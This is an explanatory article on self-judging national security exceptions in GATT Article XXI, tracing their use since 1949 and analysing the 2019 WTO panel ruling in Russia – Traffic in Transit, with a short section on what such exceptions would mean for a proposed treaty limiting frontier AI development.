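# Self-judging national security exceptions after the Russia–Traffic in Transit ruling, and what they would mean for an AI risk agreement

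## What is a self-judging security exception, and what does GATT Article XXI say?

A security exception is a treaty clause that lets a state take security measures the treaty would otherwise forbid. Governments rarely sign away the means of defending themselves, so few would join a treaty without such a clause. But a government that has promised to limit its tariffs or export bans can then claim that its security requires an exemption. The government itself, the other parties or a court could decide whether that claim is true, and the value of the original promise depends a good deal on who does.

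A self-judging clause is a treaty provision that leaves some or all of the conditions for its use to the judgment of the state relying on it (the invoking state). The typical wording is "which it considers", but "in the state's opinion" or "if the state determines" has the same effect. Schill and Briese (2009), in *If the State Considers*, found such clauses in treaties on trade, investment, extradition and mutual help in criminal cases, and identified two shared features. The state may opt out of an obligation unilaterally, and whether it may do so is judged mainly from its own point of view, not a neutral third party's. Schill and Briese argue that a clause must be worded as self-judging and cannot be presumed to be so, because a state that enters a treaty has on the face of it chosen to cooperate.

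Schill and Briese use the label "self-judging" as shorthand and warn that it does not mean the clauses are entirely self-judging. They argue that a court keeps its jurisdiction and can still check the invoking state's good faith. Not every government accepts that, and *Self-judgment in international law* (2024), an article in the *Leiden Journal of International Law*, describes the meaning and consequences of self-judgment as still contested. It is safer to treat self-judging as a matter of degree and to ask, for each clause, which conditions the state judges for itself and whether anyone may review its judgment.

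### The text of Article XXI

The best-known clause of this kind is Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which 23 governments negotiated in 1947. *General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, an official guide from the World Trade Organization (WTO), explains that the agreement commits members to treat every other member as well as they treat any, keep tariffs within agreed ceilings, treat imports no worse than domestic goods and, with some exceptions, use no protective barriers other than tariffs. Until 1994, GATT was also the name of the loose organisation that administered these rules. The WTO took over that role on 1 January 1995, and its founding treaties incorporate the old text, including Article XXI.

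The security exception in Article XXI grew out of negotiations for an International Trade Organization. Pinchis-Paulsen's *Trade Multilateralism and U.S. National Security* studies the records of those negotiations. The article opens with the words "Nothing in this Agreement shall be construed", followed by three paragraphs. Because of that opening, the exception can override any other obligation in the GATT.

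| Provision | What it covers | Reference to the state's own judgment |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Refusing to hand over information | Yes: information whose disclosure "it considers contrary to its essential security interests" |
| (b), opening words | Any action to protect essential security interests | Yes: action "which it considers necessary" |
| (b)(i) | Action "relating to fissionable materials" or their source materials | None in the subparagraph |
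| (b)(ii) | Action relating to the arms trade, and to trade in other goods "for the purpose of supplying a military establishment", directly or indirectly | None in the subparagraph |
| (b)(iii) | Action "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations" | None in the subparagraph |
| (c) | Action under the United Nations Charter to maintain international peace and security | None |

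Nearly all the argument concerns paragraph (b). Its opening words, which lawyers call the chapeau, apply to all three circumstances listed in subparagraphs (i) to (iii). The phrase "which it considers" comes directly before "necessary" in the chapeau and is not repeated in the subparagraphs. It can be read to mean that the state judges only whether its action is necessary. On a broader reading, the state also judges what counts as its "essential security interests", a term the article does not define. On the broadest reading, it even judges whether a listed circumstance, such as an emergency, exists.

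Governments have argued for both ends of that range. *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025) reprints the positions that Russia and the European Union took in a dispute about Russian limits on the transit of Ukrainian goods. Russia argued that the WTO could not determine a member's security interests, the action they require, or whether an emergency existed. The European Union argued that the phrase qualified only "necessary", that the existence of a war or emergency was a matter of objective fact, and that a panel could ask whether the state might plausibly think its measure necessary. Russia's reading would end the case once a state invoked the exception, while the European Union's would let a panel review the claim with some deference to the state.

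The words "it considers" in Article XXI can make a large difference. Article XX, the GATT's list of general exceptions, omits them in an item that permits measures "necessary" to enforce a lawful regulation. Article XX also says that such measures may not serve as arbitrary discrimination or disguised protection, a limit that Article XXI lacks. The WTO's 1994 agreements on services and intellectual property copy Article XXI closely, but the services agreement adds a duty, absent from the GATT, to inform other members as fully as possible of security measures and when they end.

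### How a case reaches a ruling

A WTO dispute begins with consultations. If they do not settle the matter within 60 days, the complaining state may ask for a panel, normally of three people who serve as individuals and take no instructions from governments. The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* (1994) makes the next steps very hard to block. The members, meeting as the Dispute Settlement Body, must set up the panel by the second meeting that has the request on its agenda, unless they decide by consensus not to. They must also adopt the panel's report within 60 days of its circulation, unless a party appeals or the members decide by consensus not to adopt it. Since the winning state would have to join that consensus, adoption is close to automatic. The losing state must then bring its measure into line with the agreement. If it does not, and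 offers no acceptable compensation, the complainant may seek authority to suspend trade benefits of equivalent value.

Appeals go to the Appellate Body, which has seven seats, assigns three members to each case and hears only questions of law. WTO members cannot adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending. That rule became more important on 11 December 2019, when the Appellate Body lost its quorum because the United States had blocked reappointments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body*.

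Before 1995, by contrast, the GATT's members had to agree by consensus to set up a panel and again to adopt its report, and the defendant took part in both decisions. A government accused of abusing the security exception could therefore refuse a panel, bargain over what the panel might examine, or hold up the report's adoption. A complaint from those years may therefore have stalled because of the procedure rather than because of anything in Article XXI.

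### Seventy years of use without an interpretation

The fullest survey of that practice is an appendix to the WTO panel report *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019). The earliest dispute it describes dates from 1949. The United States had begun licensing exports to Europe in a way that favoured countries in the Marshall Plan, its aid programme for Western Europe, and restricted shipments to the East. One stated aim was to keep out goods that would add to the East's "military potential". Czechoslovakia, a GATT member, objected that Article XXI mentions supplies for a "military establishment", a much narrower term than "military potential", which could cover practically any product. The United States cited paragraph (b)(i), and cited paragraph (a) to justify not naming the commodities it thought most strategic.

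Britain's delegate told the meeting that "every country must be the judge in the last resort" of its own security, but added that members should be careful not to undermine the agreement. Czechoslovakia asked for a decision that the United States had failed in its obligations. Seventeen members voted against, three abstained, and only Czechoslovakia voted in favor.

American officials later put considerable weight on that vote. *National Security Provisions of the GATT Treaty as Applied to Economic Embargoes* (D'Amato, 1995), a US Senate speech supporting sanctions on Iran, reprinted a 1983 memorandum by Sherman Unger, then general counsel of the Commerce Department. Unger counted 1949 as a successful defence under Article XXI and as confirmation that the GATT defers to a state's own view of its security. The record does not fully support this reading, because the vote came without agreed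 reasons and the delegates who spoke gave different ones. Cuba thought that the complaint lacked a factual basis and also that the United States had made its case under the exception, while Pakistan thought the matter should be examined under Article XXI alone. Unger was uneasy about how far the argument could go, and advised the government to avoid measures that would "debase the national security standard" and invite others to do the same.

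Sweden came close to doing that in 1975, when it announced import quotas on leather shoes, plastic shoes and rubber boots. Its shoe industry had been shrinking since the 1960s, which Sweden attributed to high production costs and a liberal trade policy. The government argued that a country must be able to make essential goods in wartime, and that the decline had become "a critical threat" to its emergency planning. Other members doubted the justification and pointed out that Sweden had supplied no detailed economic case. Sweden replied that the quotas conformed to "the spirit of Article XXI" and offered to consult anyone affected. Many delegations reserved their rights, but none took the matter to a panel. In March 1977, Sweden gave notice that it would end the quotas on leather and plastic shoes that July. Sweden's argument has some merit, since armies need boots, but it would also cover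 almost any industry that a government wished to protect.

The Falklands war of 1982 raised a different question, which was whether countries outside a conflict could invoke the emergency clause. After Argentina invaded the islands, the European Communities, Canada and Australia suspended imports from Argentina. They claimed to be exercising "inherent rights" that Article XXI merely reflected, and the Communities insisted that such measures required no notification, justification or approval. Argentina answered that most of these countries had no part in the conflict. Spain thought Britain could rely on the clause but doubted that the others could. The United States defended self-judgment by arguing that no country could join the GATT if doing so meant giving up every means short of military force to protect its security.

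Argentina then asked the members for a formal interpretation, including on whether a state outside a conflict may declare an emergency for itself. On 30 November 1982, the members adopted procedural guidelines to apply until they decided on an interpretation, which they never did. Governments agreed to keep each other informed of security measures "to the fullest extent possible", and the members recorded that states affected by such measures kept their full rights under the agreement.

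The GATT came closest to a ruling in the dispute between Nicaragua and the United States. In May 1985 the United States declared a national emergency over Nicaragua's policies and banned all trade with the country. Nicaragua said it was absurd that such a small country could threaten such a large one. The United States invoked paragraph (b)(iii) and argued that each member alone judges what its security requires. Several governments looked for middle ground. India wanted the invoking state to show a genuine connection between its security interests and the trade measure. Sweden agreed that every country defines its own essential security interests but thought the United States had read the article too broadly.

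The United States eventually accepted a panel, on condition that it could not examine "the validity of or motivation for" the American use of Article XXI. Within those limits, the panel concluded that it could find the United States neither in compliance with its obligations nor in breach of them. Nicaragua had also made a non-violation complaint, a claim that a measure, even if lawful, has taken away benefits the complainant could expect. The panel declined to rule on the principle, because no decision the members could take would have restored the lost trade. The United States recommended adoption of the report in November 1986, but Nicaragua withheld its support and the report was not adopted.

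A state could also decline to invoke Article XXI. When the United States cut Nicaragua's sugar quota in 1983, it invoked no exception and did not defend the cut under GATT rules. A panel found a breach, and the members adopted its report, which contains nothing about Article XXI and is the only adopted ruling against a measure from the conflict between the two countries. The United States kept the cut in place pending a settlement of its wider dispute with Nicaragua.

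The new procedure of 1995 made a difference the following year, when the European Communities challenged the Helms-Burton Act, a US law that penalised foreign companies for dealing in property confiscated by Cuba. The United States refused to agree to a panel in October 1996, but the members set one up anyway in November. The Communities themselves suspended the case in 1997 to negotiate, and the panel's authority lapsed in April 1998.

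Article XXI was invoked in formal proceedings over the Nicaragua embargo, so Weiler and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they write that disputing parties refrained from invoking it there until Russia did. But no panel had interpreted the article before the transit case, so both camps could cite decades of speeches but no ruling. The WTO panel in that case reviewed the whole record and found no agreement among the members on what the article means.

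### The same question for AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of developing them. An AI risk agreement would be a treaty, so far only proposed, that binds states to limits on that work in order to reduce catastrophic risk. The problem of Article XXI would be especially difficult for its negotiators because the same models serve commercial, scientific and military ends. A model that finds flaws in a bank's software so that engineers can repair them can also find flaws in another country's networks, and a single training run may produce both abilities. A government that wanted to exempt its most advanced project could therefore cite a real military purpose. Czechoslovakia's 1949 complaint that practically anything can count as military potential would apply more strongly to such a model than it did to machine parts.

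## What did the Russia–Traffic in Transit panel decide about who judges an emergency?

The first ruling on Article XXI came from a dispute over road and rail transit. Russia had stopped Ukrainian goods from taking the direct route across its territory to Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic, and Ukraine took the matter to the WTO in September 2016. Russia argued that it had acted for its security and that a panel could not review that claim. In April 2019 the panel ruled that it could review the claim and, after doing so, decided the case in Russia's favour.

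### The restrictions and the complaint

The restrictions followed the break between Russia and Ukraine in 2014. After a change of government that February, Ukraine decided not to join the Eurasian Economic Union, a trade bloc that Russia was forming with Belarus and Kazakhstan. It instead signed an association agreement with the European Union, the political part in March and the free-trade part in June. Several governments imposed sanctions on Russian companies and individuals over the events in Ukraine. Russia responded in August by banning imports of certain food and farm products from the United States, the European Union, Canada, Australia and Norway.

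Russia adopted the first transit measure in November 2014. According to the WTO panel, its purpose was to stop traders from evading the food ban. Listed plant and animal products from Ukraine could no longer enter Russia from Belarus on their way to other countries. They had to use designated checkpoints on Russia's part of the bloc's outer border.

Russia imposed harsher measures in 2016. On 1 January, the day the European Union and Ukraine began to apply their free-trade agreement, Russia suspended its own free-trade treaty with Ukraine and ordered all road and rail cargo from Ukraine to Kazakhstan to enter Russia from Belarus. Lorries that could have driven east across the border had to go north first. The cargo also needed identification seals and registration cards, which officials checked at set control points. From 1 July Russia applied the same rules to cargo for the Kyrgyz Republic.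 It also banned the transit of goods on the food list and of any goods on which the bloc charged a customs duty. The Kazakh or Kyrgyz government could request an exemption, but Ukraine told the panel that Russia had never granted one.

Ukraine relied mainly on Article V of the GATT, which requires members to let goods pass through their territory by the most convenient international routes, without distinctions based on where the goods come from, enter, leave or are going. Russia offered no defence on these points. Seventeen other WTO members joined as third parties, which may give a panel their views without making a claim of their own. Georges Abi-Saab, a former member of the Appellate Body, chaired the panel, and the other two panelists were Ichiro Araki and Mohammad Saeed.

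### Two arguments for stopping the case

Russia argued that the panel lacked jurisdiction, the legal power to decide the matter. In its view, a government need only state that it acted for its security in an emergency, and nobody else may doubt or reassess that statement. Russia asked the panel to record that Russia had invoked Article XXI and to go no further. It warned that drawing the WTO into wars and political crises would endanger the trading system. Ukraine replied that Article XXI was an affirmative defence, which the defendant must prove like any other. Otherwise, it argued, the defendant would decide the outcome instead of the panel.

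The United States wanted the same outcome as Russia but came to argue for it differently. Its trade office, USTR (2017), first wrote that the panel "lacks the authority to review" a use of Article XXI, which is close to what Russia was claiming. USTR's *Third-Party Oral Statement of the United States of America* (2018) then accepted that the panel had jurisdiction, because the members had set it up and referred Ukraine's complaint to it, but argued that the matter was non-justiciable, meaning not open to decision by a court or panel. On this view, the panel could receive submissions and hold hearings, but its only finding could be that Russia had invoked the exception.

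The panelists were sceptical, and asked the United States whether its non-justiciability argument was anything more than a claim of "a flagrant lack of jurisdiction". In USTR's *Responses of the United States of America to Questions From the Panel* (2018), the United States answered that jurisdiction is the power to hear a dispute, while justiciability depends on whether there is a legal standard for deciding it. It said there is no such standard for a state's view of its own security. Ukraine would have received a report without findings either way, but the distinction spared the United States from having to explain how a defendant could take away a panel's power after the members had conferred it.

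Other third parties held positions in between. Brazil thought that by invoking Article XXI, Russia had obliged the panel to examine the article, which was the opposite of what Russia intended. Singapore called the existence of an emergency "inherently subjective", but accepted that a government must honestly believe in the threat.

### How far "which it considers" reaches

The WTO panel first found that it could rule on Russia's objection to its jurisdiction, because international tribunals have an inherent power to decide whether they have jurisdiction. The WTO's dispute rules list the provisions that have special procedures, and Article XXI is not among them, so Russia's use of the article was part of the matter that the members had referred to the panel. Russia's objection could therefore succeed only if the words "which it considers" in Article XXI(b) give the invoking state the exclusive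 power to decide whether the article's conditions are met.

The panel accepted that "which it considers" could be read in three ways. The phrase could let a state judge only whether its action is necessary, or also what its essential security interests are, or both of these and whether the listed circumstances exist. The panel considered the broadest reading first because only that reading would have ended the case.

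The chapeau gives a state wide discretion, and the three subparagraphs confine that discretion to fissionable materials, military supply, and war or other emergency. The panel's main argument was that these limits would add nothing if the invoking state also decided whether it was within them. Under what lawyers call the principle of effectiveness, an interpreter should not read a treaty in a way that leaves some of its words without effect.

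The panel then decided that the listed circumstances were not for the state concerned alone to judge. The first two subparagraphs use the words "relating to", which the Appellate Body had already interpreted in Article XX as requiring a close and genuine link between a measure and its aim, and a tribunal can test that link. The third requires that the state acted "in time of" war or emergency, which a tribunal can check by comparing dates. Whether a war exists is a question of fact, and the panel reasoned that the same must be true of an "other emergency", since the treaty names war as one example of an emergency.

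The panel also argued from the purpose of the agreement. Governments joined the GATT and later the WTO to make trade concessions secure and predictable. The panel accepted that exceptions serve this purpose too, because wide membership required some flexibility. But Russia's reading would have turned Article XXI into what the panel called a "potestative condition", a term from contract law for a promise that binds someone only as long as they wish to be bound. Each member's obligations would then depend on "a mere expression of the unilateral will of that Member". Taken alone, this is the weakest of the panel's arguments, since governments may knowingly sign a treaty with a very broad exception, but it does put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that they did.

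### Does the grammar favour the American reading?

The panel accepted the strongest argument for the broadest reading, that the provision's words and grammar "can accommodate" it, but rejected that reading for other reasons.

The United States had relied heavily on the grammar of Article XXI. It agreed with Canada that subparagraph (iii) completes a phrase that begins in the chapeau, and that the state's own judgment governs the whole phrase. On this reading, the treaty permits any action a state considers necessary to protect its security in time of emergency. The United States told the panel that a tribunal that asks for proof of the emergency is adding a condition the negotiators did not write. It also cited the WTO's dispute rules, under which the procedure for non-violation complaints applies if a party "considers and a panel or the Appellate Body determines" that the case is of the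 right type. It argued that the negotiators evidently knew how to subject a government's opinion to a second check, and that Article XXI contains no such wording.

That comparison suggests that a panel should not second-guess whatever "considers" covers, and the 2019 panel accepted this for the necessity of a measure. But the dispute was about which parts of the sentence "considers" applies to, and the comparison doesn't help answer that.

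The panel's reasoning also has a gap, because a limit that each government applies to itself can still have some effect. A conscientious government may see that its situation is not on the list and hold back. USTR argued that members had done this. It pointed out that when Sweden restricted shoe imports in 1975, it appealed only to the "spirit" of Article XXI and never formally invoked it. On the American reading, the list would still guide governments, although nobody could enforce it. The panel noted that most past uses of the emergency clause involved armed conflict or acute crisis, not disguised protectionism, but it attached no legal significance to this.

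The text favors the panel's reading, especially when paragraph (b) is compared with paragraph (a) of the same article. Paragraph (a) lets a state withhold information on its own judgment and lists no circumstances. Paragraph (b) also refers to the state's judgment, but the drafters added three specific situations, which would be odd if they wanted the state's opinion to be decisive. Ukraine similarly argued to the panel that total discretion would leave no reason to distinguish between types of security interest. The panel's reading still depends on an inference from the article's structure, because the drafters did not state the point explicitly in 1947.

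### What the drafters said in 1947

Under the customary rules of treaty interpretation, a tribunal may use drafting records to confirm a meaning it has already reached. The WTO panel used them this way. The records contain evidence for both sides.

The text began as part of the charter for the International Trade Organization. A draft completed in New York in February 1947 put the security exceptions in the same list as exceptions for public morals and health. A ban on arbitrary discrimination and disguised protection applied to the whole list, and none of the security items referred to a state's own opinion. In May the United States proposed moving the security items to the end, so that they would apply to the whole charter.

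The American delegation then had to decide how much to leave to each government. The panel relied here on Vandevelde's study of the delegation's internal minutes. The War Department's representative wanted every member to have an independent power to interpret the exception, and the charter's disputes procedure not to apply. The delegation rejected this. It also debated two wordings. One protected any action that a member "may consider to be necessary and to relate to" the listed subjects, which would have let the member judge both whether its measure was necessary and whether it related to those subjects. The other kept the older phrase "relating to", so that a member would judge only whether its measure was necessary.

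Some delegates wanted to preserve America's freedom of action, while others feared that foreign governments would abuse the same freedom and wreck the charter. One of the latter said it would be "far better to abandon all work on the Charter" than to include a clause that let any country escape its legal obligations by claiming to act for its security. The side that wanted limits won the delegation's vote. The delegation's proposal of 4 July 1947 kept "relating to" and applied "which it may consider" to necessity.

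The United States told the panel in 2018 that Article XXI was wholly self-judging, but its own delegation had considered and voted down wording to that effect in 1947. This fits Pinchis-Paulsen's finding from American records that competing agencies produced the clause through a series of compromises. The vote is limited evidence of what the treaty means, however, because it was one delegation's private decision and a treaty expresses what all its parties agreed. The negotiators also rearranged the text in August, when they introduced the three subparagraphs of paragraph (b).

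At the public debate in Geneva on 24 July, the Dutch delegate asked what "emergency in international relations" and "essential security interests" meant, and worried that these terms opened "a very big loophole in the whole Charter". The delegate gave the example of a government that pointed to the peace treaties still unsigned after the war, declared that the emergency continued, and protected its farmers to have as much food as possible at home.

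The American delegate replied that the drafters had seen the danger, since an exception for any measure relating to a member's security interests "would permit anything under the sun". The main limit was on when a member could use the exception. The delegate said nobody would deny a state's right to determine its own security interests in wartime. The drafters used "other emergency" with the years from 1939 to 1941 in mind, when the United States was not yet fighting but had already put its trade under rigid control. The delegate called the matter "a question of a balance" because the exception had to allow real security measures without letting countries pursue commercial aims "under the guise of security".

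The panel concluded that the drafters had struck this balance by giving members some latitude to judge their interests and whether their measures were necessary, while the listed circumstances guarded against abuse. USTR objected that the delegate was explaining the older draft, which lacked the words "which it considers". USTR is right about that exchange, since the provision the delegate described had not changed since the first American text. USTR also recalled that the chairman of the meeting had defended the clause by saying that the "atmosphere" inside the new organisation would be the only efficient guarantee against abuse. The chairman would probably have mentioned tribunals if he had expected them to police the clause.

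The hardest passage to interpret came later in the same meeting, when Australia asked whether moving the exceptions to the end of the charter would put them beyond the disputes procedure. The American delegate said it would not, and the panel took this as evidence that security measures remained open to dispute settlement. But the delegate also said nobody could claim that a member acting under the exception "was violating the Charter", only that its action had harmed them and called for redress. The United States took this to mean that an injured state could bring only a non-violation complaint.

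The delegate did not say whether an action "under" the exception meant any action for which a government invokes it, which would support the United States, or only an action that meets the exception's terms, which would support the panel. Later that month, a subcommittee deleted a clause that would have allowed members to refer questions about the security exceptions to the International Court of Justice. The panel recorded this in a footnote without discussing its implications. The 1947 record is compatible with the panel's reading but would not have been enough to establish it.

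### What counts as an emergency in international relations

Once the panel had decided that it could judge whether an emergency existed, it had to define the term, because the GATT does not. It began with dictionaries, which define an emergency as a danger or conflict that arises unexpectedly and requires urgent action. It then looked at the other subjects listed in the security exception. Fissionable materials, arms, military supplies and war all give rise to defence and military interests, or to interests in keeping law and public order, so the panel concluded that an emergency must raise interests of the same type.

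From this, the WTO panel defined an emergency in international relations as a situation of armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or "general instability engulfing or surrounding a state". Political or economic differences between states, even ones that governments consider urgent or serious, qualify only if they give rise to those defence, military or public-order interests. States have such differences all the time, so if they all counted, the exception would be available in almost any year.

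The definition of an emergency includes heightened tension or general instability, which *The Russia - Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019), a post on the International Economic Law and Policy Blog from the day the ruling came out, called "a low standard". According to the post, any of the military operations the United States was then conducting around the world would meet it, although connecting such an operation to a tariff on steel would be much harder. If that is right, a large military power might be in a state of emergency almost permanently. The requirement of a defence or public-order interest keeps the definition from being broader still. How much that requirement excludes depends on how strictly a panel applies it, which later panels have had to work out in cases further from war.

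Applying the definition to Russia was awkward because neither side wanted to describe what had happened. Russia referred only to "the emergency in international relations that occurred in 2014". At the second hearing, it asked the panel whether there would be an emergency if there were unrest in a neighbouring country close to the border, that country lost control of the border, refugees crossed it, and other states imposed sanctions without United Nations approval. Asked how closely this resembled the facts, Russia's representative said there was information Russia could not disclose, and pointed to a passage in a report that Ukraine had written for a routine WTO review of its trade policy. The passage referred to Russia's annexation of Crimea and the fighting in eastern Ukraine.

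Ukraine argued that this was not enough to meet Russia's burden of proof. It also objected to the use of its own report because, under WTO rules, trade policy reviews are not meant to serve as a basis for dispute settlement. The panel allowed the reference only to identify the situation Russia meant. It found that Russia had identified the situation sufficiently by stating when it began, that it involved Ukraine, that it affected the border, that sanctions followed and that it was publicly known.

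The panel used evidence from outside the two governments to decide whether this situation was an emergency. In March 2014 the UN General Assembly had adopted a resolution on Ukraine's territorial integrity by 100 votes to 11, with 58 abstentions, which showed that relations between the two countries had become a matter of international concern. A second resolution, in December 2016, condemned the occupation of Crimea and referred to the Geneva Conventions of 1949, which apply to war and other armed conflict between states. The panel took this as recognition that the situation involved armed conflict. The sanctions that a number of countries had imposed on Russia since 2014 were further evidence of how serious the situation was. The panel needed no secret information from Russia, which paragraph (a) would probably have entitled Russia to withhold.

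The panel declined to consider who had caused the emergency. It said that responsibility was "not relevant to this determination", and that it did not need to classify the conflict under general international law. A trade panel has good reason to avoid such questions, and the words "in time of" contain no test of fault. But the panel's approach has the uncomfortable result that a state can rely on a crisis it caused. In this case, the General Assembly resolution that helped prove Russia's emergency also condemned Russia's conduct.

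Finally, the panel compared dates. The situation had existed since 2014 and continued at least until the end of 2016. Russia introduced its measures in November 2014, January 2016 and July 2016, so it had taken all of them "in time of" an emergency. This part of the test does not depend on what a measure does. Pinchis-Paulsen, Saggi and Mavroidis (2024), in *The National Security Exception at the WTO*, criticise panels in the recent security disputes for focusing more on when a state may act than on what action it takes.

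### Russia lost the argument and won the case

The panel ruled against both Russia and the United States on jurisdiction. It held that a panel must determine objectively whether the listed circumstances exist, and that invoking Article XXI is not "an incantation that shields a challenged measure from all scrutiny". The American argument failed for the same reason, because it also depended on the clause being wholly self-judging. The panel added that the International Court of Justice had rejected a similar argument about political questions, reasoning that it must take a case that depends on a legal question with a legal answer, whatever the politics around it.

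Russia nevertheless met every condition of the exception. The panel found that an emergency existed and that Russia had imposed the restrictions during it. It then checked lightly whether Russia had acted in good faith and whether the measures could plausibly serve Russia's security, and was satisfied on both. It let Russia decide whether the restrictions were necessary. Ukraine had established its right to a review, but the panel found no breach and recommended no change.

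WTO panels normally decide first whether a measure breaks a rule and only then whether an exception excuses it, as Voon (2020) explains in *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*. This panel took the exception first because it reasoned that a war or similar emergency changes the whole factual setting in which a panel would judge the measure. It then examined the transit rules in case an appeal overturned its main finding, and concluded that in normal times Ukraine would have made an initial case that all three sets of restrictions violated Article V. The United States complained that this additional analysis was merely advisory. It also called the report "seriously flawed" and accused the panel of making Russia's case for it, since Russia had presented no real argument that it met the exception's conditions.

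That last complaint has some merit, given how little Russia was willing to say. Voon is more favourable, and thinks the panel closed a major loophole while still deferring considerably to governments on security decisions. Neither party appealed, so the Appellate Body never reviewed the report, and the WTO's members adopted it on 26 April 2019. Formally it binds only Russia and Ukraine. Later panels are expected to take adopted reports into account, but they can depart from this one's reasoning more easily than from an Appellate Body ruling.

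## How much does the good-faith test check?

Russia had acted during an emergency, but it still had to satisfy the chapeau (the opening words) of Article XXI(b). The panel had not yet decided whether the words "which it considers" in the chapeau let a state judge only whether its measure is necessary, or also what its essential security interests are.

Russia claimed complete discretion over both. Seven third parties, including Australia, Japan and China, agreed that states have wide discretion at least to identify their own interests. Ukraine accepted that each state chooses how much protection it wants, but argued that "essential security interests" is a treaty term, which a panel must interpret like any other. The panel took a middle position, letting each state define its essential security interests but using good faith to limit what the state may include.

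### What a state has to explain

The WTO panel reasoned that "essential security interests" must be narrower than "security interests". It took the term to mean interests tied to the state's core functions of protecting its territory and population from external threats and keeping law and order at home. The specific interests that matter depend on a state's situation and perceptions, and can change, so the panel left it "in general" to each member to define its own.

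This definition excludes less than it seems to, since Sweden's 1975 argument for protecting its shoe industry would fit within it. Direk (2019) argues in *GATT Article XXI, the Continuous Quest for Clarifying its Material Scope* that the ruling should end the dispute over whether panels may review the exception, but that this phrase in the chapeau still needs clarification.

The panel also found a limit in the general law of treaties, codified in the Vienna Convention, which requires states to interpret and perform their treaties in good faith. It concluded that a member may not use Article XXI to get around its GATT obligations. Its "glaring example" was a state that had agreed to pursue certain trade interests within the system and then relabels them as essential security interests.

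The state must describe its interests well enough "to demonstrate their veracity", so that a panel can detect relabelling. In an armed conflict, the defence interests at stake are obvious. The further the situation is from armed conflict or a breakdown of public order, the less obvious those interests are, and the more specific the state has to be. The panel gave no examples of what would suffice in a milder crisis. Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen (2021), in *Separating the Political from the Economic*, regard it as an open question whether panels would in practice impose a heavier burden in a dispute far from war.

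Russia had to say very little to meet the test. It never stated which interests the transit rules protected, and it gave part of its account only as a hypothetical question. The panel noted that the circumstances in that question concerned the security of Russia's border with Ukraine. It considered the emergency "very close to the 'hard core' of war", so the interests at stake were clear enough without Russia spelling them out. The panel found Russia's account indirect but "minimally satisfactory in these circumstances".

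Russia also noted that it adopted the 2016 measures under a 2006 law. That law lets the president, on proposals from Russia's Security Council, impose economic sanctions in response to a foreign state's wrongful or "unfriendly" act that threatens Russia's interests and security. The panel took Russia's use of the law to show that the president and the council considered Ukraine's acts a threat. This is weak evidence of good faith, because any government can pass such a law and cite it whenever it wants to restrict trade.

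### Minimum plausibility

Good faith also governs the link between the state's interests and the measure it took, and the panel said that it applied there "most importantly". The measure must at least be a plausible way of protecting those interests. Under the panel's test, a measure fails if it is so remote from the emergency, or so unrelated to it, that the state could not plausibly have adopted it to protect the interests the emergency raised. A panel therefore does not have to be convinced that a measure protects anything, or that protection was the government's real reason. A later panel did find that one measure failed the test.

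The panel first described the test as a comparison between the measure and the state's security interests. When it applied the test to Russia, it mostly compared the measures with the emergency, because Russia had said little about its interests. That version of the test is easier to pass, because almost anything a government does to its opponent in a conflict is related to the conflict.

The 2014 rules show how indirect the link between a measure and the emergency can be. They enforced Russia's food ban, which Russia had imposed in response to foreign sanctions over the emergency, and the panel accepted that link. The panel also observed that all the measures restricted Ukrainian goods crossing Russia at a time when the conflict affected the security of the border. Ukraine had shown that some trade between the two countries continued along parts of that border, but the panel did not think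 this weakened its conclusion.

Ukraine's best evidence concerned the 2016 measures. It argued that Russia was retaliating for Ukraine's turn towards the European Union, and the dates supported this. The panel agreed that the measures were "direct or immediate responses" to the start of Ukraine's free-trade agreement with the European Union, but called this "only a partial explanation". It saw a clear correlation between the change of government in Kyiv, the decision to sign the agreement, the collapse in relations with Russia and the foreign sanctions. It therefore concluded that Ukraine's choice of trading bloc could not "reasonably be seen as unrelated" to the events that led to the emergency.

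So the panel treated Ukraine's evidence of a commercial motive as evidence that the measures were connected to the emergency. The panel had a point, since the choice between the two blocs was part of the political conflict from the beginning. But sharing an origin with the conflict does not show that the transit rules could protect Russia's territory or population. Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen call this part of the reasoning circular, and note that the panel carefully avoided deciding whether Russia was in fact retaliating.

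### Necessity, and a common summary of the ruling

Once the panel had found the measures plausible, it left Russia to decide whether they were necessary. Under Article XX, the list of general exceptions, a panel weighs how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it and how much it restricts trade. It may also ask whether a less restrictive alternative was reasonably available. The 2019 panel did none of this, reasoning that the words "which it considers" would have no legal effect if a panel could still review necessity.

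Ukraine and the European Union cited an arbitration over bananas as a precedent for some review. The WTO's dispute rules let a winning complainant retaliate in a different area of trade "if that party considers" that retaliation in the same area would not be practicable or effective, and the arbitrators reviewed the complainant's judgment on that point. The panel replied that this rule begins by requiring the complainant to apply certain principles, and that Article XXI contains no such requirement.

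| Question | Who decides | Standard | Result for Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a listed circumstance exist, and did the state act during it? | The panel | Objective finding | Yes, from 2014 |
| What are the state's essential security interests? | The state | Good faith: no relabelling of trade interests | No sign of evasion |
| Has the state explained those interests? | The panel | Enough detail to show they are genuine, and more the further the emergency is from armed conflict | "Minimally satisfactory" |
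| Is the measure linked to those interests? | The panel | Minimum plausibility | Not implausible |
| Is the measure necessary? | The state alone | No review | Left to Russia |

The panel reviewed only the three middle rows for good faith, though people often summarise the whole ruling that way. A government that sincerely but wrongly believes it faces an emergency will lose, because the panel decides that question for itself. If the sincere mistake is about whether its measure is necessary, the government will win, provided it meets the other conditions. In the middle rows, the panel looked at whether Russia's account and its measures fitted the known facts, and did not try to find out what Russian officials were thinking.

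### What the trade data suggest about Russia's motives

Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen did the economic analysis that they think the panel should have done. Ukraine's exports to Kazakhstan fell by 49% in 2014, to about $1.07 billion, then by a third in 2015 and by 44% in 2016, to about $400 million. Exports to the Kyrgyz Republic, which were much smaller, fell by 24%, 26% and 47% in the same years. In 2017, Ukraine's exports began to recover everywhere except in these two countries, and even exports to Russia grew.

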